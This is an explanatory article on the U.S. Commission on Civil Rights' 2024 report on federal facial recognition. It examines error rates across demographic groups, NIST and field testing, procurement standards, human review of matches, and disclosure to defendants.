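# The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' 2024 recommendations on testing and overseeing facial recognition

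## The Commission, its 2024 report and the errors that concerned it

Facial recognition technology (FRT) is software that compares face images and scores how likely they are to show the same person. By 2024, U.S. federal agencies used it to look for criminal suspects and to check travellers at airports and borders, and some local housing agencies had bought it with federal money. On 19 September 2024, the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights published a study of these uses, *The Civil Rights Implications of the Federal Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, with recommendations to Congress and the agencies. Many of the recommendations respond to the concern that the software sometimes picks out the wrong person, and has done so more often for some groups than for others.

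Congress created the Commission in 1957 as an independent, bipartisan agency. The President and Congress appoint its members, who numbered eight in 2024. They investigate, collect information on discrimination, appraise federal laws and policies, and report to the President and Congress. They have some power to demand evidence, and in March 2024 one member, J. Christian Adams, offered to support a subpoena for information from the Justice Department. But they cannot make rules, and agencies do not have to take their advice.

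### How the report came about

Mondaire Jones, a former Democratic congressman from New York who joined the Commission in 2023, proposed the topic. At a Commission business meeting, he moved to add a discussion and vote on it to that day's agenda. Gail Heriot, a conservative member who later declined to vote for the resulting report, seconded the motion. In December 2023 the Commission voted unanimously to investigate the Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Housing and Urban Development (HUD).

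The Commission invited all three departments to a public briefing on 8 March 2024, but only Homeland Security came. Jones said at the briefing that the other two seemed "embarrassed by their failures", according to Government Executive's *Civil Rights commission digs into government use of facial recognition*. HUD replied that it had already answered the Commission's long list of written questions, and Justice said that its testimony would follow. Both did send written testimony, and all three departments answered the questions, so the Commission got written evidence but could not question HUD and Justice in person at the briefing. By September Jones had softened his criticism, saying that the two departments had taken it "very seriously", according to FedScoop's *Civil rights commission finds 'concerning lack of federal oversight' of facial recognition*.

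Several witnesses at the briefing argued that testing the matching software alone leaves out the camera, the lighting and the people who operate the system. On 18 April three commissioners (Jones, the chair Rochelle Garza and the Republican Stephen Gilchrist) therefore visited the Maryland Test Facility, a laboratory that Homeland Security funds to test whole systems on volunteers. Commissioners reviewed drafts in April and June and voted on 12 July.

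The departments reported very different uses. At Justice, the FBI and the U.S. Marshals Service searched faces mostly to generate leads in criminal investigations and to find people they already knew of. At Homeland Security, Customs and Border Protection compared the faces of travelers entering at every international airport and leaving from 53 airports, as well as at 40 seaports and in all pedestrian lanes at the northern and southwestern border crossings. One of its officials said at the briefing that the technology had caught more than 1,900 impostors. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) used it to check passengers' identities at security checkpoints. HUD did not use the technology itself, but public housing agencies that receive its grants had installed cameras with the software, and HUD kept no list of them. In April 2023 it barred new purchases under one safety grant but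 left existing systems in place.

The Commission found that no federal law or regulation expressly authorised or limited these uses of FRT. More general laws still applied. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how agencies handle personal records, and Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by anyone who receives federal funds, whatever tools they use. But no statute set terms for the technology across the government. The Commission also described an unsuccessful attempt in Congress to repeal the TSA's "existing authorization" to use FRT, which is in tension with its finding that no law expressly authorised such use.

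### Matching, thresholds and two kinds of error

The software turns each face image into a string of numbers, called a template, and measures how similar two templates are. Developers train it on photographs in sets of three, two of one person and one of somebody else, until images of the same person score high and images of different people score low. If the training set includes few people from a group, the software tends to recognise people in that group less accurately.

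Agencies use facial recognition in two ways. Verification, or one-to-one (1:1) matching, compares a face with one stored image to check a claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Identification, or one-to-many (1:N) matching, compares an image of a face, called the probe image, with a gallery of stored images to find out who the person may be.

In either case the software produces a score, and someone has to set the match threshold, the lowest score that counts as a match. A false positive occurs when the system reports images of two different people as the same person, and a false negative when it fails to match two images of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. The Justice Department told the Commission that a phone, for example, needs a high threshold because the owner can type a password instead, while airport security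 can set a lower one because an officer can check the result against other information. The airport example fits a search for wanted people better than an identity check, where a low threshold lets more impostors through.

Which type of error causes harm also depends on how facial recognition is used. A false positive in a police search casts suspicion on the wrong person, while a false negative at an apartment building's entrance locks out a tenant.

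Suppose an agency runs 10,000 searches for people who are not in the gallery, so that every reported match is wrong. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the system would report 10 false matches. If the rate for another group is ten times as high, 10,000 such searches for members of that group would produce 100. Researchers call such a gap between groups a demographic differential. The ratio alone does not show how many people are affected, because ten times a very small rate may still be very small. Bertram Lee, a technology policy expert, told the Commission that a one-to-many system with a vendor-claimed accuracy of 99.8% could still misidentify hundreds or thousands of people.

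In police searches, the software often returns a list of the most similar faces in the gallery and leaves the choice to a person, so a search for someone who is not in the gallery still produces a set of lookalikes. In its slides on one-to-many search, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives aircraft boarding and access control as examples of searches that rely on a threshold, and it reports accuracy by rank separately. A false positive rate describes searches that use a threshold and is less informative about the candidate lists detectives see.

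### What NIST has measured

Nearly every figure in this debate comes from NIST, a measurement laboratory within the Department of Commerce. Developers anywhere may submit algorithms to its Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) free of charge, and between 2017 and early 2024 NIST evaluated 1,633 prototypes from 376 developers. Participation is voluntary, and the tests use stored images.

The most frequently quoted figures are now seven years old and come from NIST's 2019 test of 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images. False positive rates differed between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, depending on the algorithm. They were higher for Black people and people of East Asian descent than for White people, for women than for men, and for the elderly than for the middle-aged. False negative rates varied much less, often by factors below three.

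The best algorithms did far better, with small or undetectable gaps in some applications. NIST noted at the time that the most equitable one-to-many algorithms also ranked among the most accurate. The Commission nonetheless found that false positives were likely for certain groups "even with the highest-performing algorithms". These statements are easier to reconcile when verification and identification are considered separately. A January 2024 study by the National Academies of Sciences, on which the Commission drew heavily, concluded that the gaps persist in verification even with the best algorithms and good photographs, and that they usually but not always carry over to identification.

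False negatives, or missed matches, depend strongly on image quality, as NIST explains on its page *FRTE Demographics*, so better cameras and lighting should reduce them. These improvements cannot be relied on to close the gap in false positives.

In 2022 NIST proposed a new summary measure for verification algorithms. It divides the highest error rate of any group by the geometric mean of the rates for all groups, so 1 means parity. Almost every algorithm scored between 1 and 2 for false negatives. The trade outlet Biometric Update reported in *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* that scores for false positives ranged from slightly over 6 to over 300. The company Corsight AI claimed leadership in reducing bias with a score of 20.63.

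These scores are not directly comparable with the 2019 factors because their baseline is an average, not the rate of the best-scoring group. If two groups have false positive rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, the geometric mean is 1 in 10,000, so the algorithm scores 10, although the first group's rate is 100 times the second's.

NIST publishes the measures in a table broken down by age, sex and race, which it updated on 5 March 2025. The 2022 range is therefore dated, and newer algorithms may do better. Overall accuracy has improved. Slides by Patrick Grother, the NIST computer scientist who testified to the Commission, track one Denver developer's algorithms from 2017 to 2026 and describe the trend as "broad durable gains". Grother also warns that agencies may keep running old algorithms. An agency that wants to know its own error rates has to find out which product and version it uses,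 because the worst figures from 2019 and the best current ones may not apply to it.

Commissioner Glenn Magpantay cited a much-quoted 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru in which error rates ran from 0.8% for lighter-skinned men to about 35% for darker-skinned women. The study tested software that classifies a single face, for instance by sex, rather than software that matches faces. The Commission left classification software out of its inquiry.

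### The recommendations

The Commission grouped its recommendations by the body that would have to act.

- Congress should direct and empower NIST to evaluate the algorithms that vendors sell to law enforcement, report error rates by demographic group, and write a protocol for testing systems as deployed. It should require such tests at least "bi-annually", with public results, and tie federal grants to national training standards for the people who review matches. It should also give anyone whom misuse of FRT harms a legal remedy, including civil damages.
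- Chief AI Officers, the officials responsible for each agency's use of AI, should develop those training standards and work with NIST on field tests, taking the Maryland Test Facility as a template. Where FRT is "rights-impacting", a category from the White House budget office's memo M-24-10, they should look for disparities in real use, mitigate those that lead to unlawful discrimination, and consult affected communities.
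- Departments using FRT should publish a use policy, audit their own searches, offer a clear way to opt out in appropriate settings, and publish verified accuracy results by group. They should treat a match as only part of the basis for an arrest and disclose its role to suspects, their lawyers and judges. They should buy only systems that meet "NIST's minimum accuracy level", with continuing training and support from vendors. Justice, Homeland Security and HUD should rewrite their grant materials to match.

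### The vote and the dissatisfied

Progressives and conservatives held equal numbers of seats on the Commission, so neither side could adopt anything alone. On 12 July 2024 the members approved the report by seven votes to none, with Heriot abstaining. They then adopted the findings and recommendations by six to none, with Heriot and Peter Kirsanow abstaining (*Business Meeting*, 2024). Adams and Gilchrist joined the progressives in both votes. Jones later wrote that an evenly divided Commission had not agreed on findings and recommendations in recent years.

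Reaching agreement probably required some restraint. The adopted text contains no ban or moratorium, although Garza called in the Commission's press release for suspending use of the technology wherever tests find a disparity, until it is fixed.

Heriot abstained mainly for lack of time. Commissioners received the ten-page first draft of the findings and recommendations on 3 July, nine days before the vote, and she wrote that she had not mastered the issues well enough to vote with confidence. She called the result "a first impression by a subset of the Commission at best". She also thought that, when choosing between systems, overall accuracy mattered more than the ratio between groups. Kirsanow, who had voted for the report itself, published no statement.

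The complaint about haste has some merit. Jones could fairly answer that members had seen drafts of the report since April, but the findings and recommendations were a separate document, and the final version, cut to six pages, went out at 3:43 p.m. the day before the meeting. The published text shows some signs of hurry. It recommends that NIST tie federal grants to training standards, which is an unusual task for a measurement laboratory. Just before voting yes, Magpantay spoke of a minimum accuracy of 99% for every demographic group, perhaps recalling a witness's proposal. The adopted text contains no such number, and in his own written statement he asks for 98%.

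Adams voted yes despite a different objection. He wrote that the report dealt with the accuracy of the technology and hardly at all with the danger that a government might use it against peaceful dissenters. In his view, the threat to political freedom grows as the error rate falls, because a more accurate system is better at picking protesters out of a crowd. Heriot, who welcomed FRT as far more reliable than eyewitnesses, shared the fear and pointed to China's camera network.

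Better testing does not answer this objection, and may strengthen it if agencies adopt more accurate systems as a result. Published policies, audits and opt-outs are more relevant to it, but the Commission proposed no limit on searching the faces of people at a demonstration. Adams called the report "merely a beginning" and wrote that his vote should not be read as an endorsement of mass surveillance.

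## Testing systems in use and setting standards for vendors

NIST's figures measure how a product's software performs on NIST's images. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights wanted agencies to find out how often their own systems fail, which requires a different kind of test. Testers use three kinds of test, which differ mainly in how much the tester controls.

| Test | What it measures | What testers control | What it misses |
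|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm test | How well the software matches stored images | The images, the gallery and the threshold | Cameras, lighting and operators |
| Scenario test | How a camera and an algorithm work together on volunteers in a mock setting, such as an airport checkpoint | The volunteers, the equipment and the lighting | Uncooperative people and the conditions of the real site |
| Operational test | How an installed system performs on the people who pass through it | Very little | Often, who those people really are |

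### What NIST's programme covers

A developer who wants an evaluation sends NIST a prototype algorithm. NIST runs it on stored photographs, measures its errors, speed and sensitivity to flaws in the images, and posts the results online with the developer's name. Most algorithms come from company laboratories and some from universities. NIST accepts them continuously and now checks every new one for the gaps in accuracy between demographic groups that it measured in 2019.

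The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024) told the Commission that NIST tests algorithms on passport-style photographs and on poorer ones from cameras in immigration lanes. It also said that the share of mugshot database searches that missed the right person ranged from 0.12% to 50%, depending on the algorithm. A buyer can therefore avoid many errors just by consulting NIST's results before choosing a product.

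The Commission still found NIST's testing programme insufficient. Because developers choose whether to take part, an agency may buy software that NIST has never tested. The tests also take place in a laboratory, without the agency's cameras or the officers who read the results. Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project at New York University compared this to testing a Formula 1 engine without the car, the driver or the track.

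The chief executive of Clearview AI, which sells face searches to police, said its algorithm found the correct face among 12 million photographs with 99.85% accuracy in NIST's laboratory test, Biometric Update reported. But Clearview has collected billions of images, and a larger gallery contains more lookalikes. Police also search with grainy stills from security cameras, and the Commission found no publicly available or standardised test on such images.

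The FBI has also relied on NIST's figures. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that the FBI had not tested its photo system enough to know how often searches went wrong, and had not tested the outside databases it searched. In 2019 the GAO found no progress on either point. In 2024 the Justice Department gave the Commission NIST's latest accuracy scores for the FBI's algorithm, which were above 99.88% for searches against arrest photos and above 99.25% for searches that started from a webcam image. The department gave no rates by demographic group. If accuracy here means finding the right person, misses could reach 12 in 10,000 for the arrest photo searches and 75 in 10,000 for the webcam searches. Security footage is usually less clear than a webcam image, so searches that start from it may miss more often.

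Patrick Grother of NIST told the Commission in March 2024 that the agency would resume its Face in Video Evaluation that year, according to Biometric Update. The evaluation measures how well algorithms identify, or correctly ignore, people who appear in video. Video is closer to police work than mugshots are, but the evaluation still tests algorithms without an agency's own cameras, settings or staff.

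### The Maryland Test Facility

The Department of Homeland Security opened the Maryland Test Facility in 2014 to test ways of checking travellers as they enter and leave the country. At the time of the commissioners' visit, a contractor, SAIC, ran it for the department. Its main events were annual trials called Biometric Technology Rallies. Volunteers stated their sex and race, and staff measured their skin tone with a colorimeter. The volunteers then walked through a mock checkpoint while a commercial camera photographed them, and testers ran the photographs through several algorithms to identify them. This let the testers see whether a failure came from the camera or the software. The facility had drawn 3,657 volunteers from 102 countries, aged 18 to 84, by November 2023.

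In 2021 the laboratory tested fifty combinations of camera and algorithm, with and without face masks, against a benchmark of 95% accuracy. In 2022 volunteers came through in groups of two and four, and the camera system had to pick the best photograph of each person. Results varied between products in an earlier trial, which Homeland Security announced in January 2021. The median system identified 93% of people without masks and 77% with them, while the best system identified about 100% and 96%.

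Between 2018 and the visit in April 2024, the laboratory tested more than 200 combinations. Its researchers told the Commission that most errors came from the cameras. Often the system failed to get a usable picture in the time allowed. The visitors saw twelve photographs of one volunteer, taken by different cameras on the same day in the same light, and the person's skin tone varied widely.

Results from a mock airport are a poor guide to police searches of security stills. Better cameras mostly reduce false negatives, not the gaps in false positives that matter more for wrongful arrests. The volunteers in Maryland also cooperated with the camera, and a detective who has one still from a shop's security system cannot retake it with a better camera.

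Scenario tests are also expensive, and the laboratory could run them only several times a year. Its own researchers told the Commission that only an operational test can fully determine how a system works in use.

### What the Commission asked for

The Commission wanted NIST to evaluate police algorithms, report their errors by group, and write "an operational testing protocol" for agencies. Congress would direct NIST to require "at least bi-annual testing of FRT systems as actually deployed". Independent experts, such as biometrics laboratories or qualified academic ones, would carry out these tests, or the tests would follow a protocol that independent experts had developed and the legislature had approved. The second option seems to let an agency test itself. Either way, the results would have to be public, in language that a non-technical reader can follow, with an explanation of their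 limits. Homeland Security's engineers had suggested a different division of labour, in which developers arrange laboratory tests, the firms that assemble a system arrange scenario tests, and whoever deploys it is responsible for operational tests.

"Bi-annual" can mean twice a year or every two years, and the Commission did not say which it meant. The engineers said that Homeland Security's 2023 directive on face recognition requires a test at least every three years. Testing twice a year would mean six tests in the time the directive requires one. Testing every two years would be only slightly more frequent than the directive requires, with three tests in six years instead of two.

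The engineers also recommended a new scenario test whenever something important changes, such as the camera, the surroundings or the people who use the system. They gave the example of a system tested on people aged 18 to 65 and later opened to those aged 12 to 95. Retesting after such changes seems better than retesting on a fixed schedule, or at least a useful addition to it. With a fixed schedule alone, a change can go untested for months or years, and an agency may have to repeat a costly test when nothing has changed.

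### Knowing the right answer

To count errors, a tester has to know who each person really is, which is often impossible in the field. The Maryland researchers named this lack of reliable information, especially about people's race and sex, as a weakness of operational tests. At an airport, an impostor who fools both the camera and the officer is recorded as a correct match. The problem is worse for police searches. Clare Garvie of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told the Commission that nobody has "ground truth data" on how often those searches are right. A conviction doesn't show that a match was correct, because most cases end in plea bargains and some innocent people plead guilty to avoid a longer sentence.

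Measuring rare errors also requires very large samples. Suppose an agency wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its false positive rate is below 1 in 10,000. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials would be 0.9999 to the power *n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 30,000. So the agency needs about 30,000 error-free trials, and must know the right answer in each. A single error would raise the number to about 47,000. The agency would need about 600,000 error-free trials in all to show the same for a group that makes up 5% of the people tested.

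The FBI's photo system handled 34,014 investigative searches in fiscal year 2023. Even if the correct result of every search were known, a group that made up 5% of the searches would account for only about 1,700. That is enough, at best, to show that the error rate for that group is below roughly 1 in 570.

Testers can avoid part of the problem by sending volunteers whose identities they know through the live system. This works well for measuring missed matches and failed photographs, since 300 passes without an error show a failure rate below 1%. Testers can also save the pictures from the installed cameras and compare every volunteer with every other. A thousand volunteers make almost 500,000 pairs, although the pairs are not independent because each face appears in 999 of them. Neither method reproduces a search that tries to identify a stranger from a blurred still image.

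The field tests at the center of the Commission's proposal can therefore find bad cameras, frequent misses and large gaps between groups, but they are weak at detecting very rare false positives in small groups. Those will still require image collections like NIST's. A good protocol would specify which test to use for each kind of error.

### British tests of police systems

Two British police forces, London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police, did something close to what the Commission later recommended. They already knew from NIST's results that their algorithm was high-performing, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), but they still asked the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, to test it in operational environments. The NPL's evaluation (2023) covered live cameras, later searches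 with still images, and searches that an officer starts on the spot.

NEC's software found the right person in 100% of both kinds of still-image search, with no significant difference by sex or ethnicity, according to the campaign group StopWatch. The Justice Department told the U.S. Commission that the FBI had considered this study. But a perfect hit rate does not measure how often software matches the wrong person, and results for one product used in Britain are weak evidence about an American system.

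NPL did measure false positives in a later test of different software. The Home Office, the interior ministry, and police bodies commissioned the test in winter 2023 to examine the algorithm that trained operators in every force use to search the Police National Database. Quinn reported false positive identification rates, the shares of searches for people not in the database that still return a match, of 5.5% for Black subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 0.04% for white subjects. According to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, these rates came from a test at "a lower setting", presumably a lower match threshold.

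These figures show how much an agency can miss if it looks only at results for other products or thresholds. They do not isolate the effect of field conditions, because results depend on the software and its setting as well as the images.

According to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police forces successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. If the more accurate version was the same software at a higher threshold, the forces accepted more false matches in return for more leads. This matters for the Commission's proposals because testing alone does not prevent that choice. Publishing the results at least lets outsiders object to it. Even the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact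 with the Home Office and police, its deputy commissioner said in *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

The Home Office said that it had since bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias, according to the report in the AI Incident Database. A test with too few trials can produce that result even when the gap between groups is large, so readers also need the number of trials for each group. NPL has also tested an algorithm from the company Idemia for a planned national matching service, as the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) describes. It has also tested a live system from Corsight, the subject of Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*.

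### Rules for buying

The Commission wanted verified accuracy results from departments, either from NIST's programme or from "a similar government-validated third-party test". In its covering letter, it puts this duty on federal grantees instead. It also wanted vendors to provide support, including software updates, so that accuracy stays high for every group in real use. These demands can conflict, because an update may replace the algorithm whose results the department has published. A contract could solve this by requiring a fresh test before the department installs a new version.

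The Commission recommended that all FRT the government buys meet "NIST's minimum accuracy level", but it gave no figure for that level and cited no document that sets one. It noted elsewhere that NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to managing the dangers of AI, contains no numerical recommendation for the accuracy of face recognition. The Commission also recommended that police departments with federal grants use only algorithms that NIST has evaluated and that reached "a sufficiently high level of performance". A purchasing officer could not apply either rule until someone had chosen a number.

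Brian Finch, a lawyer who testified at the briefing, proposed that federal money pay for a one-to-many system only if its false positive rate in NIST's tests was below a set maximum across demographic groups. He left it to the government to choose the maximum.

Magpantay called for at least 98% accuracy for all groups but did not define accuracy. If the standard allows a 2% false positive rate, 10,000 searches for people who are not in the gallery could produce 200 false matches. The British database software, at the setting NPL tested, would fail even this standard for Black and Asian subjects. But Magpantay wrote that many of the top 100 algorithms have error rates below 1% in every group, so the standard would exclude few of the leading products.

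Any such rule also has to specify the type of error, the threshold, the kind of image, the size of the gallery and how finely to divide the population. The researcher Joy Buolamwini told the Commission that with NIST's top-listed algorithm, West African women aged 65 and over were more than 3,000 times as likely to get a false match as Eastern European men aged 20 to 35. Broad categories such as "women" or "Black people" would hide most of that gap.

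The National Academies study recommended requiring federal grant recipients to use images that meet a quality standard and systems that return no candidates when none reaches a minimum similarity score. The FBI's system, by contrast, returns at least two candidates, and 20 by default. The Academies' similarity threshold would prevent some lists made up entirely of lookalikes, which a vendor's accuracy score cannot do.

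Heriot gave a numerical example to support her view that overall accuracy matters more than the ratio between groups. One system has an error rate of 0.01% for one race and 0.1% for another, a ratio of ten to one. A second has rates of 20% and 30%, a ratio of only three to two. The first is better because it produces far fewer false matches for both races. Finch's ceiling would also lead to choosing the first system, unlike a rule based only on ratios.

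Heriot's percentages count false positives as a share of all positive identifications, which can differ greatly from the false positive rates that NIST reports. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 passers-by for 10 wanted people, and the software wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It produces about 100 false matches and at most 10 correct ones. The false positive rate is 0.1%, but the error rate on Heriot's measure is over 90%. A police chief who mistook the 0.1% for Heriot's measure would trust the system far too much.

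Her example also does not cover the difficult case, because the first system is better for everyone. Suppose instead one system errs in 0.1% of identifications for a majority and 1% for a minority, while another errs in 0.6% for both. If the minority accounts for a tenth of identifications, the first system errs in 0.19% overall and the second in 0.6%. Heriot's principle favours the first, although the minority would be better off with the second, and her example gives no reason why they should accept that system. Such conflicts may be uncommon in one-to-many searches, since NIST found in 2019 that the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate.

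## Notice, human review and training in the agencies

Even a well-tested system sometimes matches the wrong person. The consequences depend on the official who reads the result and on whether the person affected learns that software was involved. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights made recommendations on both.

### Notice, opt-outs and disclosure

The Commission's recommendations include public use policies, opt-outs "in appropriate settings", and disclosure of facial recognition's role to suspects, their lawyers and judges. Agencies should also state on their websites that they use the technology, and police should name the product when they make an arrest and in any later charging document.

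An agency can do one of these duties well and neglect the others, though they are easy to confuse because each involves telling people something. For example, an agency can publish a policy on its website without telling a defendant that a search of his face started the case. A suspect also cannot expect to opt out of an investigation.

The Commission did not define "appropriate settings", but airport security is an obvious one. In January 2025 the TSA was matching faces at more than 80 airports and planned to expand to over 400, and signs told travellers that the scan was optional, according to Nextgov's *TSA's facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025). For the opt-out to work, travellers have to see the sign before they reach the camera, and officers have to accept a refusal without making them wait longer or explain themselves. *Comply to Fly?* (Buolamwini, Raman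 and Dean, 2025) studied how travellers experience the scans, and one of its three recommendations is to prevent and redress disrespectful treatment.

Some travellers had no alternative to facial recognition. In March 2024 the TSA announced that migrants without proper photo identification would have to let it compare their faces with Homeland Security's records before a domestic flight. The agency would not let them fly if it could not find a match.

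Opting out may also make a checkpoint less secure, because an officer then compares the face with the document by eye. White, Kemp and colleagues found in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014) that Australian passport officers accepted 14% of photographs of someone other than the person in front of them.

Public housing poses a harder problem. Representative Yvette Clarke said that buildings in her New York district used face recognition in place of keys, according to The Record's *Federal civil rights watchdog sounds alarm over DOJ, DHS and HUD use*. Michelle Ewert, a law professor who testified to the Commission, wrote that low-income tenants in such buildings must choose "between privacy and housing". The Commission accepted that disclosure and consent are not enough in housing, but it did not say what kind of opt-out would work.

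Disclosure to defendants matters because no law expressly requires it. Clare Garvie told the Commission that police had used facial recognition in hundreds of thousands of criminal cases and had rarely told the defence. Prosecutors must hand over evidence that favours the accused, under the Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *Brady v. Maryland*. But when a defendant pleads guilty, no court decides whether that duty covers a face search.

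A defence lawyer who knows the name of the product can look for its error rates in NIST's results, although the version matters too. The Commission did not ask police to hand over the probe image or the rest of the candidate list, which would often be more useful than the product's name, for instance if the software had ranked three other people above the defendant.

### Why a reviewer may miss a false match

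People are poor at comparing photographs of strangers, which limits the human review that police and vendors often cite as a safeguard against false matches. A facial recognition search makes the comparison harder by returning lookalikes. Reviewers may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it.

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin of the Maryland Test Facility measured how much a suggestion sways people. They gave 376 volunteers a paper test with twelve difficult pairs of faces. The volunteers rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from certain the faces were of different people to certain they were of the same person.

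One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", and were told either that a computer had made the decision or that a human had. Each pair carried one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the rest, so the labels were unrelated to whether the faces matched. The researchers excluded 33 people who misjudged pairs of celebrities, leaving 343.

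| Label shown | Pairs of different people accepted as a match | Pairs of the same person accepted as a match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

Volunteers therefore accepted a false match about 50% more often when the label read "same person" than when it read "different people". The comparison with no label is less certain because the margins of error overlap slightly.

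The researchers also used two standard measures to check whether the labels distracted people from the faces or made them more willing to declare a match. Sensitivity, the ability to tell true matches from false ones, is *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the share of true matches accepted, *F* is the share of false ones accepted, and *z* converts a proportion into its position on the normal curve. The criterion, how much resemblance a person requires before declaring a match, is −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

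The volunteers could tell faces apart about as well with either label. Their sensitivity was 1.24 with "same person" and 1.38 with "different people", a difference within the margin of error. But they required less resemblance to judge a match after reading that the faces were of the same person. Their criterion was clearly lower with "same person", at 0.05, than with "different people", at 0.27.

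It made no difference whether the label supposedly came from a computer or a human, although more volunteers distrusted other people's judgement (18%) than a computer's (8%). "Automation bias" may therefore be too narrow a name for the effect. Katie Kinsey told the Commission that one officer often reviews the software's result, a second reviews the first officer's decision, and an eyewitness may then confirm it. If each of them knows the previous answer, the extra checks add less than they seem to. Howard and colleagues suggest that examiners could decide without seeing the algorithm's answer, and a third party could then combine the two answers.

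The experiment used invented labels and untrained volunteers, so its percentages do not apply to police work, but other studies have found the same general effect. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, found that people have more trouble overruling a wrong label than judging a pair unaided. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found a stronger effect when the faces wore masks. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that people also rely more on the algorithm when they are in a hurry. It also describes experiments in which advice from a real algorithm made people more accurate than they were alone. Software can therefore improve a reviewer's average accuracy even though the reviewer remains bad at catching its mistakes.

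### Are untrained reviewers wrong half the time?

The Commission found that, without specialised training, reviewers "make the wrong decisions about matches half the time". Its source was an Australian experiment reported in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015). Participants saw a passport applicant's photograph and eight similar faces that software had picked from more than a million passport photographs. They had 18 seconds to choose the same person or answer that the person was absent. Half of the sets of eight included the right person, usually in a photograph several years old.

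Students and members of the public answered 47.6% of the lists correctly. Passport staff who used the software in their daily work answered 48.1% correctly, and specialist examiners 69.1%.

The Commission's figure is right for this task, but the Commission words it as a general error rate. The Maryland volunteers, who compared one pair at a time, were right about 75% of the time. The Australians were right half the time, which is better than chance, since choosing at random among the nine possible answers would have been right 11% of the time. However, someone who answered "absent" every time would also have scored 50% without ever finding a match.

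The wording also suggests that training solves the problem. The passport staff had received some training and checked about 60 lists a day, yet they did no better than the students, and staff with longer service were no more accurate. The examiners did better mainly because they chose the wrong face less often, which is the error behind wrongful arrests. But only seven of them took part, and they still got three lists in ten wrong. Their advantage may have come from training, feedback from colleagues or natural ability.

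### Training standards and audits

The Commission proposed national training standards for people who review matches before investigators see them. The GAO told the Commission that Homeland Security Investigations was the only agency that required staff to take training before using face recognition services.

The Australian results suggest a standard should require reviewers to pass a test, not just attend a course. Individual passport officers scored from 20% to 85%, so White and colleagues proposed selecting staff by measured ability. They also suggested inserting known matches into the lists that staff check at work. An agency could use the same method to measure how often its reviewers accept a false match.

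The Commission proposes that departments audit their searches for compliance with policy, and that police commanders be able to review what each officer has searched for. Clearview AI's chief executive told the Commission that the company already requires users to enter a case number and type of crime for every search. These records may expose an officer who looks up a neighbour, but they do not show whether a match was correct.

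Audits should use the system's own logs, because agencies do not always know what their staff use. Five federal agencies told the GAO that they had not used Clearview between April 2018 and March 2020, but BuzzFeed News reported in 2021 that the company's internal data indicated that they had.

### Robert Williams and the "leads only" rule

Many police forces already treat a match as a lead to investigate, not as proof. Detroit had such a policy when its police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in front of his family in 2020, after face recognition misidentified him. Victoria Nourse, the Commission's vice chair, used the case to show that a general rule is not enough.

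A detective can follow the rule and still arrest the wrong person. If the software returns a lookalike and the detective puts that person's photograph in a lineup, a witness may pick it because it resembles the offender. The identification then seems to be a second piece of evidence, but it depends on the software's match.

A witness's choice from a lineup is weaker evidence of guilt if a wrong match is likely to resemble the offender. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a match has a 50% chance of being right, and that a witness picks the real offender from a lineup 60% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time. If the witness picks the suspect, the chance of guilt rises to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.1), or 86%. If an innocent suspect would instead be a lookalike whom the witness would pick 40% of the time, the chance of guilt rises only to 60%.

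Williams sued with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union, and the 2024 settlement added much more specific rules:

- Before holding a photo lineup, detectives need independent and reliable evidence that links the suspect to the crime.
- A match and a lineup identification together are never enough for an arrest warrant. Detectives must document other evidence, and supervisors must approve it.
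- The lineup may not include the photograph that the software matched, and nobody may tell the witness about the match.
- Officers must record the quality of the probe image and the size of the candidate list, and must give prosecutors documentation that the defence can obtain.
- Only officers with training in the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour, may use it.

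The Commission itself made a weaker recommendation, that a match be "only part of a multi-factor basis for an arrest". A match plus a lineup identification could meet that standard. Armando Aguilar, an assistant police chief in Miami, gave the Commission a photo lineup as an example of the checks his detectives make after a match. He added that they also gather other evidence, and that his department had never used FRT to identify a suspect who was later exonerated.

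Under Detroit's rules, police who have only a blurred still and one witness may be unable to proceed even when the match is right. That seems a reasonable tradeoff, since a lookalike is most likely to be arrested in such cases.

### Local arrests and federal money

Nourse also pointed out that state and local police made over ten million arrests in 2019, while federal agencies made about 200,000, or 2% of the total. Rules for federal agents would therefore not apply to most arrests. However, her figures count all arrests and do not show which agencies use facial recognition most often.

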